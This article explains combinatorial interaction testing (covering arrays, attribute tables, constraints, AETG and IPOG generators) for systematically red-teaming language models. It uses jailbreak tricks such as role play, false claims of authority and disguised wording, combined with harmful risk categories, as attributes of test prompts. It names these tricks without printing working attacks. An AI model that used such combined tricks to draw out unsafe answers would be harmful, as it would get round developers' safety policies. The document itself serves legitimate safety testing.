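# Combinatorial interaction testing across prompt attributes for language models

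## What combinatorial interaction testing is

Combinatorial interaction testing is a method for choosing tests when a system's behaviour depends on many settings. The tester draws up a short list of tests in which every pair of settings, or every triple, occurs at least once, instead of trying every combination. Software engineers have used the method since the 1980s on systems such as compilers, telephone services and web applications. Since 2023, a few research groups have applied it to large language models, where the settings are properties of the prompt, such as its language or the output format it asks for.

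The method addresses how quickly the number of possible test prompts multiplies as attributes are added. Suppose a tester wants to know when a chatbot gives harmful answers, and describes each test prompt by ten categories of risk, eight attack styles (such as role play or a false claim of authority), six personas, five languages and four formats. These short lists give 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 9,600 combinations, and adding one more attribute with only three settings would make it 28,800.

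Faced with numbers like these, many testers fix a default prompt and change one setting at a time. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, write that the literature on format, persona and urgency in prompts has "overwhelmingly evaluated these factors one at a time". In the chatbot example, this approach takes only 29 prompts, but they contain just 122 of the 424 possible pairs of settings because no prompt differs from the default in more than one setting. The missing pairs would do no harm if the effects of the settings added up, since the tester could then predict any combination from its parts. Otherwise, the results mislead testers about the prompts people really send, which routinely combine several settings.

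The other common approach is to have people or an attacking model write prompts freely within a brief. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods of this kind. Some of the instructions asked for any kind of misbehavior, while others named a single risk area and listed its subcategories. The researchers call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery" because the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. If so, testers may as well make that decision explicit by listing the combinations the tests must include.

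Such exercises are called red-teaming, which *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines as probing a deployed model with adversarial inputs to find prompts that elicit unsafe outputs. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each response counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted, as in *PersonaTeaming* (2025), which adds personas to automated red-teaming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the measured rate of harm even though the model has not changed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about differences in attack success rates rest on rates that are not comparable.

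### Definitions and the smallest example

An attribute, which software testers call a factor or parameter, is a property of a prompt that the tester varies, such as language. A value is one setting of an attribute, such as Swahili. A t-way combination is a choice of one value for each of t attributes. For example, Swahili with a nurse persona is a pair, and Swahili with a nurse persona and JSON output is a triple. The full grid is every combination of values of all the attributes. For the chatbot, the full grid has 9,600 combinations.

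A covering array is a list of rows, each giving a value for every attribute, in which every allowed t-way combination of values occurs at least once. The number t is the strength of the array. Constraints are rules that exclude impossible or meaningless combinations. A row is only a specification, so somebody still has to write one or more prompts that fit it.

The smallest useful case has three attributes with two values each. The full grid has eight combinations. If 0 and 1 stand for the two values, the four rows 000, 011, 101 and 110 make a covering array of strength 2:

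| Row | Language | Persona | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | English | none | plain prose |
| 011 | English | nurse | JSON |
| 101 | Swahili | none | JSON |
| 110 | Swahili | nurse | plain prose |

Any two columns of the array contain all four combinations of their values. The three pairs of columns give twelve pairs of values in total, and each of the four rows covers three of them, with no repeats. Changing one attribute at a time also takes four prompts (000, 100, 010, 001) but covers only nine of the twelve pairs. It misses Swahili with a nurse, Swahili with JSON, and a nurse with JSON. The array omits half of the eight triples, including Swahili, nurse and JSON together, so testing at strength 2 would miss a failure that needed all three.

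### Full factorials, orthogonal arrays and covering arrays

Statisticians call an experiment that runs the full grid a full factorial design. For small grids, it is a better choice than a covering array because it leaves out no combination of any size and lets the experimenter estimate the effect of each value and each interaction separately. Jadhav and colleagues ran all 27 combinations of three formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, and *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five on-off features of a prompt. Covering arrays are useful when the grid is too large to run in full.

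An orthogonal array sits in between. At strength 2, it must contain every pair of values of any two attributes equally often. The four rows above satisfy this too, since each pair occurs exactly once. For four two-valued attributes, *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the minimum for a covering array as five rows, such as 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. An orthogonal array needs eight, because equal frequencies require the number of rows to be a multiple of four, and four rows have room for only three such attributes. In the five-row array, the first two attributes take the values 1 and 1 twice and every other pair once. A covering array can be shorter because it doesn't require equal frequencies, but equal frequencies make it easier to compare averages fairly.

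The gap becomes very large when attributes have different numbers of values. *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software* (Grömping, 2024) compares the designs for six attributes with 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 values. The full grid has 3,360 combinations, the orthogonal array 1,680 and the covering array 56. An array of strength 2 needs at least 56 rows here, because the two largest attributes have 7 × 8 = 56 pairs of values and each row can hold only one of them. By the same reasoning, the chatbot example needs at least 80 rows.

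Adding attributes requires few extra tests. Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997) proved in *The AETG System* that, for a fixed strength, the number of tests need grow only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. For forty attributes with three values each, they report 21 tests that contain every pair, compared with about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ tests in the full grid. The number of tests grows faster with the number of values per attribute and, above all, with the strength.

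### From field trials to language models

*Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) traces the method to the experimental designs that Ronald Fisher and his contemporaries developed in the 1920s to improve agricultural production. In the 1980s, software testers inspired by Genichi Taguchi, who promoted orthogonal arrays in industry, began using the arrays as templates for test suites. These designs never fit software testing perfectly. According to the 2019 slide deck *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker), a traditional experiment has few factors and measures a continuous quantity, which interactions raise or lower. A program has many inputs and either passes or fails, and interactions between inputs change the path that execution takes through the code.

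One of the first published uses on software is *Orthogonal Latin Squares* (Mandl, 1985), which describes tests for Ada compilers, some dated 1980. One test had four attributes with four values each: the left operand, the right operand, the comparison operator, and which operands were literals and which were variables. Mandl cut the 256 combinations to 16 by overlaying two Latin squares, grids in which each symbol occurs once in every row and every column. Mandl argued that the 16 tests yielded about as much useful information as all 256, but did not count the faults that each set would catch. Mandl also wanted to test equality and inequality, but left them out because they would have brought the number of operators to six, and no suitable pair of Latin squares of order six exists.

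Keizo Tatsumi of Fujitsu found the way around this in 1987 through two observations, which Kacker and colleagues highlight. First, software tests need each combination only once, so equal frequencies are unnecessary. Second, the test suite must leave out invalid combinations, such as Internet Explorer on Linux, where the browser does not run. An orthogonal array cannot skip such a pair, but a covering array can. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a constraint removes two of 36 configurations, and a nine-row covering array contains every valid pair in the remaining 34.

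By then, mathematicians had been studying the same objects for decades under other names. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) credits Kleitman and Spencer, and independently Katona, with finding the exact minimum number of rows for pairs of two-valued attributes; Lawrence and colleagues place these results around 1970. The phrase "covering array" comes from a 1993 paper by Neil Sloane, and Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows explained the link to software testing in 1998. The method was already in industrial use by then. Cohen and colleagues report that their AETG system, which generated such tests at the telecommunications research company Bellcore, shortened the design of a good test plan from one or two months to one or two weeks.

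Combinatorial testing can be applied to a prompt, which is free text, by varying the prompt's attributes. Kuhn and colleagues take the same approach to a find-and-replace function, whose only two inputs are free text. They test properties of those inputs, such as the length of the search string, whether it contains quotation marks or blanks, and whether it occurs in the file. Seven such properties make 2,592 combinations, but 19 tests cover every pair of values. The example came from a real vulnerability, an overflow that occurred only when the search string and its replacement were each one character long.

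In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023), Garn, Kampel, Leithner and their co-authors set out to pioneer the method for language models. They took yes/no questions from the BoolQ benchmark and swapped words for synonyms according to a covering array of strength 2. They assumed that the swaps preserved each question's meaning, so they could check the models' answers against the benchmark's own. The models they tested, T5 and LLaMa, are now outdated, and the attributes were word positions in a sentence, which are very different from attributes such as persona or attack style. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues later took a similar approach to the order of options in multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025).

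### What the method takes for granted

Testing only a small share of the possible combinations relies on the assumption that most failures come from low-order interactions, meaning that only a few values have to coincide. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, states this assumption explicitly. Kuhn and colleagues state that if every fault needs t or fewer variables to trigger it, a test suite with all t-way combinations is nearly as good as an exhaustive one. Failure reports for conventional software support this condition, since the researchers found no fault in them that needed more than six variables. This may be partly because of how programmers write code, as the number of variables per fault in untested software roughly matches the number of conditions in its `if` and `while` statements. Programmers don't write a language model's behaviour as `if` statements,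 so the assumption needs separate evidence for these models.

Even where it holds, it holds only for the listed attributes. Kacker and colleagues also take from Tatsumi the warning that faults involving factors or settings nobody chose may never show up. A perfect array over language, persona and format can miss a weakness that depends on conversation length.

Grömping makes explicit an assumption that software testers usually leave unsaid, that the same test gives the same outcome every time. Under that assumption, a single passing test rules out a fault in every pair of values in that row of the array. But a language model defines a probability distribution over responses, and *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* notes that a fixed prompt configuration therefore yields a random output. If a pair of values produces a harmful answer one time in five, a single prompt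 with that pair will look safe four times in five, so including the pair once in the array is not enough to show that it is safe.

The other problem is wording. A "nurse persona" can be a three-word aside or a page of invented biography, in any tone and anywhere in the prompt, and the model may respond differently to each version, whereas "Linux" in an operating system test means more or less one thing. SBA Research, an Austrian research centre that develops combinatorial tests for language models, names the many possible phrasings of an input as a central difficulty. The problem is much milder for the find-and-replace function, where a tester must pick one string to represent all strings that contain a blank. A row that combines the nurse persona with Swahili counts as covering that pair, even though it tests only one wording of the persona.

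## Choosing the attributes, their values and the combinations to exclude

A program can generate a covering array, but someone first has to write the table it works from, which lists the attributes, their values and the constraints. Software testers call this table an input parameter model, which Qin and colleagues define as having these three parts. Researchers have written far less about making the table than about generating tests from it. Tzoref-Brill and Maoz (2015), in *Lattice-Based Semantics for Combinatorial Model Evolution*, cite a survey in which only about 5% of publications on combinatorial testing dealt with this step. Making the table can take a lot of work, as the 42 industrial tables they collected had 18 attributes and 32 constraints on average.

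### Listing attributes and dividing them into values

A prompt doesn't come with a list of settings, so the tester has to identify its attributes by asking questions about it. Simon Fraser University's course page *Black-Box Testing* uses this approach for a search command. Each question becomes an attribute, and the possible answers become its values. For a chatbot, a tester might ask who the user claims to be, what language the prompt is in, what form the answer should take, and whether the prompt uses a trick to get past a refusal.

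There are always more possible attributes than a tester can use. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Q: What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, advise developers to start from guesses about how their application fails, and to use it heavily or recruit friends to do so if they have no guesses yet. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends requirements over use cases as a source of attributes. A chatbot's closest equivalent to requirements is its developer's policy on what it should refuse, so risk category is an obvious attribute.

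Testers can also borrow published lists. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) took 14 safety categories from one dataset, and six writing styles and five persuasion techniques from another. The red-teaming system in *CART* (2026) has a default list of 12 risk categories, nine capability categories and 12 strategies. Borrowed lists have gaps too. *CART* includes consistency across languages as a capability category but has no language attribute, so covering every pair of categories would not guarantee a Swahili prompt for each risk.

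The next step is to divide each attribute into values. According to NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), any two inputs that share a value should affect the program in the same way, although this may not always hold in practice. The guide's example is a program that admits ordinary employees only between 9 am and 5 pm on weekdays. The program should treat every minute between those hours alike, so the tester can divide the day at the hours given in the specification and test a handful of times instead of all 1,440 minutes.

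There is no specification of which values a language model will handle alike. A tester may pick Swahili to represent languages with little training data, but the model could handle Swahili well and Yoruba badly. The tester can check a value by writing several different prompts for it. If long prompts from a nurse often fail and short ones rarely do, prompt length should be an attribute in the table.

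Extra values usually add more tests than extra attributes do, so NIST's guide recommends at most eight to ten values per attribute, and a NIST web page recommends at most ten or twelve. In the chatbot example, an eleventh risk category would raise the lower limit on the number of rows from 80 to 88, while a new yes/no attribute would leave it unchanged. *Input Variables vs. Test Parameters*, a draft text on combinatorial testing, gives the example of a search command, much like the find-and-replace function, for which dropping three of the seven attributes would reduce the number of tests only from 19 to 16.

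Long lists of values also leave less data for each combination. For *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 fictional Indian personas to audit how language models treat people with different identities. But 47 combinations of caste and socioeconomic status had fewer than 50 personas each, too few for the researchers to test.

It helps to try each value alone before combining it with others. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes doing this for a benchmark that puts many instructions into one prompt. The researchers tried each candidate instruction alone on three models, tuned its difficulty, and rejected it if models still followed it less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. An instruction that models never follow would make every combination containing it fail. Similarly, in safety testing, if one attack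 style works every time, every row that contains it will fail, and the tester will learn nothing from those rows about the persona or the language. The tester should report that style as a separate failure and remove it from the array until the developer has fixed it.

Anything the tester doesn't vary should stay fixed, or it will vary by accident. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024) gives the example of generating summaries, where there could be 200,000 or more combinations. The researchers use expert knowledge to decide which interactions matter. They might vary the prompt type and generation settings but fix whether the input includes the code documentation, because they are already confident in that choice. For a chatbot, the fixed settings might be the model version, system prompt, sampling temperature and number of turns. Fixing a setting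 at one value adds no rows to the test set, but the results then apply only to that value.

### The running example

For the chatbot with 9,600 combinations, the finished table might look like this:

| Attribute | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | fraud, hacking, weapons, illegal drugs, violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, privacy, misinformation | 10 |
| Attack style | plain request, or any mixture of role play, false authority and disguised wording | 8 |
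| Persona | none, nurse, student, journalist, engineer, pensioner | 6 |
| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Swahili | 5 |
| Format | plain prose, bullet points, table, JSON | 4 |

The persona is who the user claims to be, while in role play the user asks the model to play a character. False authority is a false claim that someone in charge has approved the request. Each of the three tricks can be present or absent, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 attack styles, including the plain request that uses none of them.

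To count the pairs, multiply the numbers of values for every two attributes and add up the results. There are ten ways to choose two attributes out of five:

10×8 + 10×6 + 10×5 + 10×4 + 8×6 + 8×5 + 8×4 + 6×5 + 6×4 + 5×4
= 80 + 60 + 50 + 40 + 48 + 40 + 32 + 30 + 24 + 20 = **424 pairs**

There are also ten ways to choose three attributes:

10×8×6 + 10×8×5 + 10×8×4 + 10×6×5 + 10×6×4 + 10×5×4 + 8×6×5 + 8×6×4 + 8×5×4 + 6×5×4
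= 480 + 400 + 320 + 300 + 240 + 200 + 240 + 192 + 160 + 120 = **2,652 triples**

Every row contains ten pairs and ten triples. A single row therefore covers 2.4% of the pairs but only 0.4% of the triples.

### Splitting and merging attributes

The tester could replace the attack-style attribute with three yes/no attributes: role play, false authority and disguised wording. The full grid would still have 9,600 combinations, but a covering array would guarantee coverage of different combinations of values.

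If attack style is one attribute, every covering array must include all eight styles, and an array of strength 2 must also pair each style with every risk category, persona, language and format. If three tricks are each a yes/no attribute, with 1 meaning that the trick is present, the four rows from the smallest example (000, 011, 101 and 110) cover every pair of values. These rows include the plain request and the three combinations of two tricks, but they leave out each trick on its own and all three together. *Input Variables vs. Test Parameters* gives a similar example with passwords. If a valid password must be long enough, contain a digit and contain a special character, an array of strength 2 might not include any valid password, because validity depends on all three attributes.

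Splitting an attribute also weakens the array's guarantee of covering its combinations with other attributes. Suppose the model fails only when a prompt combines role play, false authority and Swahili. In the merged table, this is a pair of one attack style and one language, so an array of strength 2 must include it, but in the split table it is a triple, which an array of strength 2 may miss. At the same strength, merging never weakens the guarantee as long as the merged attribute lists every mixture.

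Merging requires more rows. To cover every pair, the merged table needs at least 80 rows because there are ten risk categories and eight attack styles, while the split table needs at least 60 because there are ten risk categories and six personas. A fourth trick would double the number of attack styles to 16 and raise the merged table's minimum to 160, but the split table's would stay at 60. The difference can be much larger. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a study of visual question answering, uses 20 image distortions and 20 text distortions, which need 400 rows as two attributes but only 25 when type and severity become separate attributes.

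Many published lists get neither benefit, because they merge the tricks into one attribute without listing the mixtures as values. Ugarte and colleagues put slang, misspellings and role play under one attribute, writing style. Each row has only one writing style, so no row can combine role play with slang, whatever the strength of the array. If one prompt can have two of the values, the tester should either make them separate attributes or add the mixture as a value.

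Some descriptions are still better kept as a single value than split into several attributes. *PersonaTeaming* argues that a persona is more than another descriptor in a fixed grid, because a language model draws a tone, a motive, a situation and a pretext from it when writing the prompt. Splitting the nurse into an occupation, a tone and a motive would produce many implausible personas. Keeping the nurse whole avoids this, but if the nurse's prompts fail, the tester can't tell whether the occupation or the tone was responsible without writing new prompts that change one of them at a time.

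### Writing the constraints

Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*, distinguish hard constraints, which rule out combinations that cannot run, from soft constraints, which rule out combinations the tester sees no point in running. Prompts blur this distinction because a language model will give some answer even to a prompt that contradicts itself. The model may ask what the user meant, and a judge may then record that answer as safe. Wu and colleagues call the resulting problem masking. A row that violates a constraint doesn't properly test any of the valid combinations in it, yet the tester may count them as covered.

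Deleting invalid rows after the array is generated can remove the only test of a valid pair. NIST's guide gives an example of ten tests that cover every pair of components in a computing platform. Two of them run Internet Explorer on Linux or Mac OS X, where it isn't available. Deleting those two also removes the only test of Linux with the IPv6 network protocol, which is a valid pair. If the tester instead tells the generator that any operating system other than Windows XP requires Firefox, it finds nine tests that cover every valid pair. The constraint shortens the array in this example, but Wu and colleagues note that constraints can also lengthen it.

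Constraints usually take the form of a forbidden combination or an if-then rule, and testers can translate one into the other. "JSON never goes with role play" means the same as "if the format is JSON, there is no role play". Rules can also jointly exclude combinations that nobody listed. In a word processor, text cannot be both superscript and subscript. If the tester adds a rule that bold text must be superscript, bold subscript becomes impossible too, and an array generator that fails to derive this exclusion will try to cover a pair that no row can contain.

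An attribute that applies only under some values of another needs a different kind of rule. Suppose the tester adds an attribute for who supposedly approved the request, such as a doctor, a court or an employer. It applies only to prompts that make a false claim of authority. Without a rule, the generator will still fill in "court" for some other prompts and count pairs like court and Swahili as covered, although no court appears in the prompt. Wu and colleagues describe adding a void value, meaning "not applicable", with rules that make the attribute void exactly when it doesn't apply.

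Sometimes the tester can remove a constraint by changing the table. Wu and colleagues describe merging two conflicting attributes into one that lists only their valid combinations, though they warn that this tends to produce larger test suites. Changing a definition can be simpler. If false authority meant lying about one's own job, the four attack styles that include it would clash with having no persona. Forbidding those four pairs would also remove 76 triples and 800 of the 9,600 combinations. The running example instead defines false authority as claiming that somebody else approved the request, which anyone can do, so it needs no constraints and keeps all 424 pairs.

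Deciding what counts as contradictory takes judgement. Rahul and colleagues gave each persona a religion in which its caste occurs, which ruled out combinations such as a Brahmin Muslim. They assigned the other attributes independently and kept the resulting contradictions, such as a man described as lesbian, so that they could estimate the effect of every combination. They acknowledge that an unusual answer about such a persona may be a reaction to the contradiction and not to the two identities together.

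For safety tests, the better default is to exclude too few combinations rather than too many, because an unnecessary constraint removes a combination from every later test and nobody will notice that it is missing. Keeping an unnecessary row only adds a few prompts, and a person who reads the response can see whether the model was merely confused. Realism is also a poor reason to exclude a combination when the prompts represent attackers, who don't have to write realistic prompts.

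When most combinations are valid, Husain and Shankar recommend generating the full grid and having a language model filter out the combinations that don't make sense. This works for small grids, but filtering a large one involves thousands of separate decisions that nobody is likely to check. A dozen written constraints do the same job, and a colleague can review them.

### Drafting the table with a language model

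A language model can also write the first version of the table. Deborah Furman and colleagues from IBM describe doing this in two stages in *Combinatorial Test Design Model Creation using Large Language Models*, an experience report presented at the software testing conference ICST in 2025. They first asked the model for attributes and values, which it supplied easily in common testing scenarios. They then asked for additional use cases, which helped reveal possible interactions and constraints. They see this as a way for newcomers to produce a basic table with less knowledge of the subject. The report is good evidence that a model can write a useful first draft for ordinary software, but it gives little information about how many important attributes the model leaves out.

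*LLM Based Input Space Partitioning Testing for Library APIs* (2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to partition the possible inputs of software library functions. The tool triggered 404 exceptions or errors and found 13 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which is evidence that partitions drafted by a model can help find real faults. However, a chatbot's failures are often harder to recognise than crashes.

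In a closer parallel, *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that use tools such as email. They had a language model list the sequences of steps an agent might take and how each could go wrong. The model then turned each outline into concrete tests, varying the user's role, the business setting and how much the user left to the agent's judgement. With 500 tests for each method, this exposed more unsafe behaviour than asking a model directly for unsafe scenarios. The main targets were small models from 2024, but the comparison supports deciding what to vary before writing any prompts.

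Husain and Shankar similarly recommend writing 20 combinations for test prompts by hand before asking a model for more, because the manual work helps developers understand the problem. They also find that a model left to invent combinations tends to produce generic ones and miss rare cases. A covering array generator includes the rare combinations automatically, but it doesn't help with attributes that the model failed to suggest.

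Experts can guard against such omissions by contributing both before and after the model does its part. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models make decisions that fit a given character, experts drafted summaries of all the scenarios, using a published framework of how situations differ. A language model expanded the summaries, and experts reviewed the results. A tester could do the same with the attribute table, taking the headings from published research and having the model fill in the values.

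### Failures that depend on an unlisted attribute

Tatsumi warned about failures that depend on an unlisted attribute. A covering array of any strength is not guaranteed to catch them, and a tester who does find one may blame the wrong attribute. Suppose a chatbot refuses harmful requests that users type but obeys them when they appear inside a pasted document. If some test prompts happen to contain pasted documents, the tester may blame the language or persona in those rows.

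Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much existing tests leave out. They turned the cases in three safety benchmarks for agents into short lists of rules, added the rules to the agents' instructions, and ran newly generated scenarios. More than 20% of these scenarios still led to unsafe behaviour. The measure is rough because it depends on how well the rules capture each benchmark and on which new scenarios the model happened to generate. Chen and colleagues do not claim to have found every possible unsafe interaction, because the space of them has no limit.

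The usual reply is that the table doesn't have to be right the first time, because testers can add an attribute when a failure reveals one and then generate a new array. Industrial testers already work this way. Tzoref-Brill and Maoz examined 65 revisions of 42 industrial tables and found that 52% added something, 26% split an existing part into finer ones and 14% merged parts.

Revising a table can make its constraints wrong without the tester noticing. In one example, an online shop ships orders by air or ground, and orders for immediate delivery must go by air. The tester can write this constraint as "immediate delivery requires air" or "immediate delivery rules out ground", and the two are equivalent until somebody adds shipping by sea. The first version then forbids immediate delivery by sea, while the second allows it. A tester who adds a value should therefore reread every constraint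 on that attribute.

The reply is good, but it only works if somebody notices the failure. If two prompts written for the same row of the array get consistently different results, something outside the table must be causing the difference. Other clues have to come from outside the array, such as from user complaints or red-teamers who work without a table. Husain and Shankar tell developers to compare their synthetic prompts with real ones as soon as real ones are available.

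As another check, software testers can measure how many of a program's branches the tests reach, and NIST advises revising the table if a covering array reaches much less than 100% of them. A language model's code has no comparable branches for each kind of prompt. Researchers have instead tried counting the neurons that a set of tests activates, but Wan and Wang point to an evaluation in which activating more neurons did not reliably mean finding more defects.

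## Building the covering array and measuring coverage

With the table of attributes finished, a tester can work out how short a covering array could possibly be before generating one. The reasoning that gave at least 80 rows for pairs works at any strength: an array of strength t needs at least as many rows as the product of the t largest numbers of values. For the chatbot, with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4 values, the limits are:

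| Strength | Minimum number of rows | Share of the full grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 × 8 = 80 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 10 × 8 × 6 = 480 | 5% |
| 4 | 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 2,400 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 9,600 | 100% |

This is only a lower limit, and sometimes no array reaches it. For four two-valued attributes, the formula gives four rows, but the shortest array has five.

### Two arrays built by hand

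Some tables are simple enough to fill in with arithmetic. For example, *ASTRAL* (Ugarte et al.) uses 14 safety categories, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques. The full grid has 420 combinations, and covering every pair takes at least 14 × 6 = 84 rows.

Number the categories from 0 to 13, the styles from 0 to 5 and the techniques from 0 to 4. List all 84 pairs of a category i and a style j, and give each pair the technique (i + j) mod 5, which is the remainder after dividing i + j by 5. Each cell below is one row of the array, and the number in it is the technique:

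| Category | Style 0 | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 | Style 4 | Style 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
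| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

There are 84 + 70 + 30 = 184 pairs to cover, and the proof that the array contains them all has three parts:

- **Category and style (84 pairs).** The table has one cell for each.
- **Category and technique (14 × 5 = 70 pairs).** Fix a category and read across. Moving one style to the right raises i + j by one, so the first five cells contain five consecutive remainders, which are all five techniques.
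- **Style and technique (6 × 5 = 30 pairs).** Fix a style and read down. The first five cells again contain all five techniques.

No array can have fewer than 84 rows, so this one is as short as possible. Any five neighbouring rows and columns of the table form a Latin square. Kampel (2024) notes in *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing* that Mandl used Latin squares for compiler tests.

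The array covers a much smaller share of triples. With only three attributes, each row is one triple, so the 84 rows cover 84 of the 420 possible triples, or 20%. Each category appears with each style under only one of the five techniques.

A similar trick works for the chatbot. Number the values of each attribute from 0 in the order of the table in the previous section, with the plain request as attack style 0. List all 80 pairs of a risk category i and an attack style j, and fill in the other three attributes as follows, where ⌊i/2⌋ means i/2 rounded down:

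- persona = (i + j) mod 6
- language = (i + 2j) mod 5
- format = (⌊i/2⌋ + j) mod 4

For example, i = 3 and j = 0 give a plain request about illegal drugs from a journalist, in Arabic, with the answer in bullet points. The 80 rows contain all 424 pairs, so this table can be covered with the lower limit of 80 rows. They also contain 800 of the 2,652 triples, or 30%, which is the most 80 rows can hold, since each row has ten triples and none repeats.

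Formulas like these are hard to find for larger tables, and a single constraint can make them unusable. Most testers therefore use a program, which usually builds the table by one of two methods.

### Building row by row: AETG

The AETG system of Cohen and colleagues gave its name to a family of greedy methods, which build one row at a time and try to fit as many new combinations as possible into each. For pairs, the steps are:

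1. List every allowed pair that no row contains yet.
2. Start a new row with the value that occurs in the most pairs on the list.
3. Go through the other attributes in random order. For each one, choose the value that forms the most listed pairs with the values already in the row.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to make several candidate rows. Keep the one with the most listed pairs and cross those pairs off.
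5. Stop when the list is empty.

Suppose a tester has two languages, two personas and three formats. There are 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 pairs, and the lower limit is six rows. One possible run, with a single candidate for each row, goes like this:

| Row | Language | Persona | Format | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | none | plain prose | 3 |
| 2 | Swahili | nurse | table | 3 |
| 3 | English | nurse | JSON | 3 |
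| 4 | Swahili | none | JSON | 3 |
| 5 | English | none | table | 2 |
| 6 | Swahili | nurse | plain prose | 2 |

The later rows add fewer new pairs, as is typical of greedy methods, so a tester who runs out of money partway through has already covered most of the pairs. Here, the first four of the six rows cover 12 of the 16 pairs.

Several values often tie for the best choice, and programs commonly break ties at random. Two runs can then produce different arrays, sometimes of different lengths. The documentation of hbutils, a Python library with an AETG generator, advises users to fix the random seed to reproduce a result. Saving the array itself alongside the test results is also worthwhile.

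### Building column by column: IPOG

The other method, in-parameter-order, starts with a complete array for a few attributes and adds the remaining attributes one at a time. The slide deck *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* illustrates it with a grid the same size as the one above. The generator first writes all four pairs of values for the first two attributes, here language and persona. It then adds the third attribute in two stages.

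In horizontal growth, the generator extends each existing row with the value that covers the most new pairs. In vertical growth, it adds new rows for any pairs that are still missing. With the attributes renamed, the example from the slides becomes:

| Row | Language | Persona | Format | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | none | plain prose | horizontal |
| 2 | English | nurse | table | horizontal |
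| 3 | Swahili | none | JSON | horizontal |
| 4 | Swahili | nurse | plain prose | horizontal |
| 5 | Swahili | none | table | vertical |
| 6 | English | nurse | JSON | vertical |

After horizontal growth, four pairs are missing: English with JSON, Swahili with a table, no persona with a table, and a nurse with JSON. Vertical growth adds two rows, each covering two of these pairs. Adding a fourth attribute would repeat both stages, starting from these six rows. In the 84-row array, horizontal growth covered every pair, so vertical growth wasn't needed.

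*IPOG* (Lei, Kacker and colleagues) extended the method from pairs to any strength. For triples, the generator begins with every combination of values for three attributes, then adds the fourth attribute. The order in which it handles missing combinations affects the length of the array, because two combinations can share a row only if they don't require different values of the same attribute. *Improving IPOG's Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme* (Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, 2015) replaced the arbitrary order with one based on graph colouring, which groups items that don't conflict. This reduced the number of tests for many real systems.

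Neither method guarantees the shortest array. According to Kampel, nobody knows an efficient general way to construct the shortest arrays or calculate how long they are. Slower search methods, such as simulated annealing, have found many of the shortest known arrays at small sizes. Simulated annealing makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer of the bad ones. Most tools still use methods like AETG and IPOG because they run quickly and can handle constraints and attributes with different numbers of values.

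### How the number of rows grows

For two-valued attributes and pairs, mathematicians do know the exact answer. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, restate it: the largest number of attributes that N rows can handle is the number of ways to choose ⌈N/2⌉ items from N − 1, where ⌈N/2⌉ means N/2 rounded up. This gives:

| Rows | Most two-valued attributes |
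|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 35 |
| 10 | 126 |
| 14 | 1,716 |

Going from 10 attributes to 126 adds only four rows, but the number of values per attribute matters much more. According to *Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, the size of a pairwise test set is roughly proportional to the square of that number, so doubling the values for every attribute takes about four times as many tests.

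### Constraints during generation

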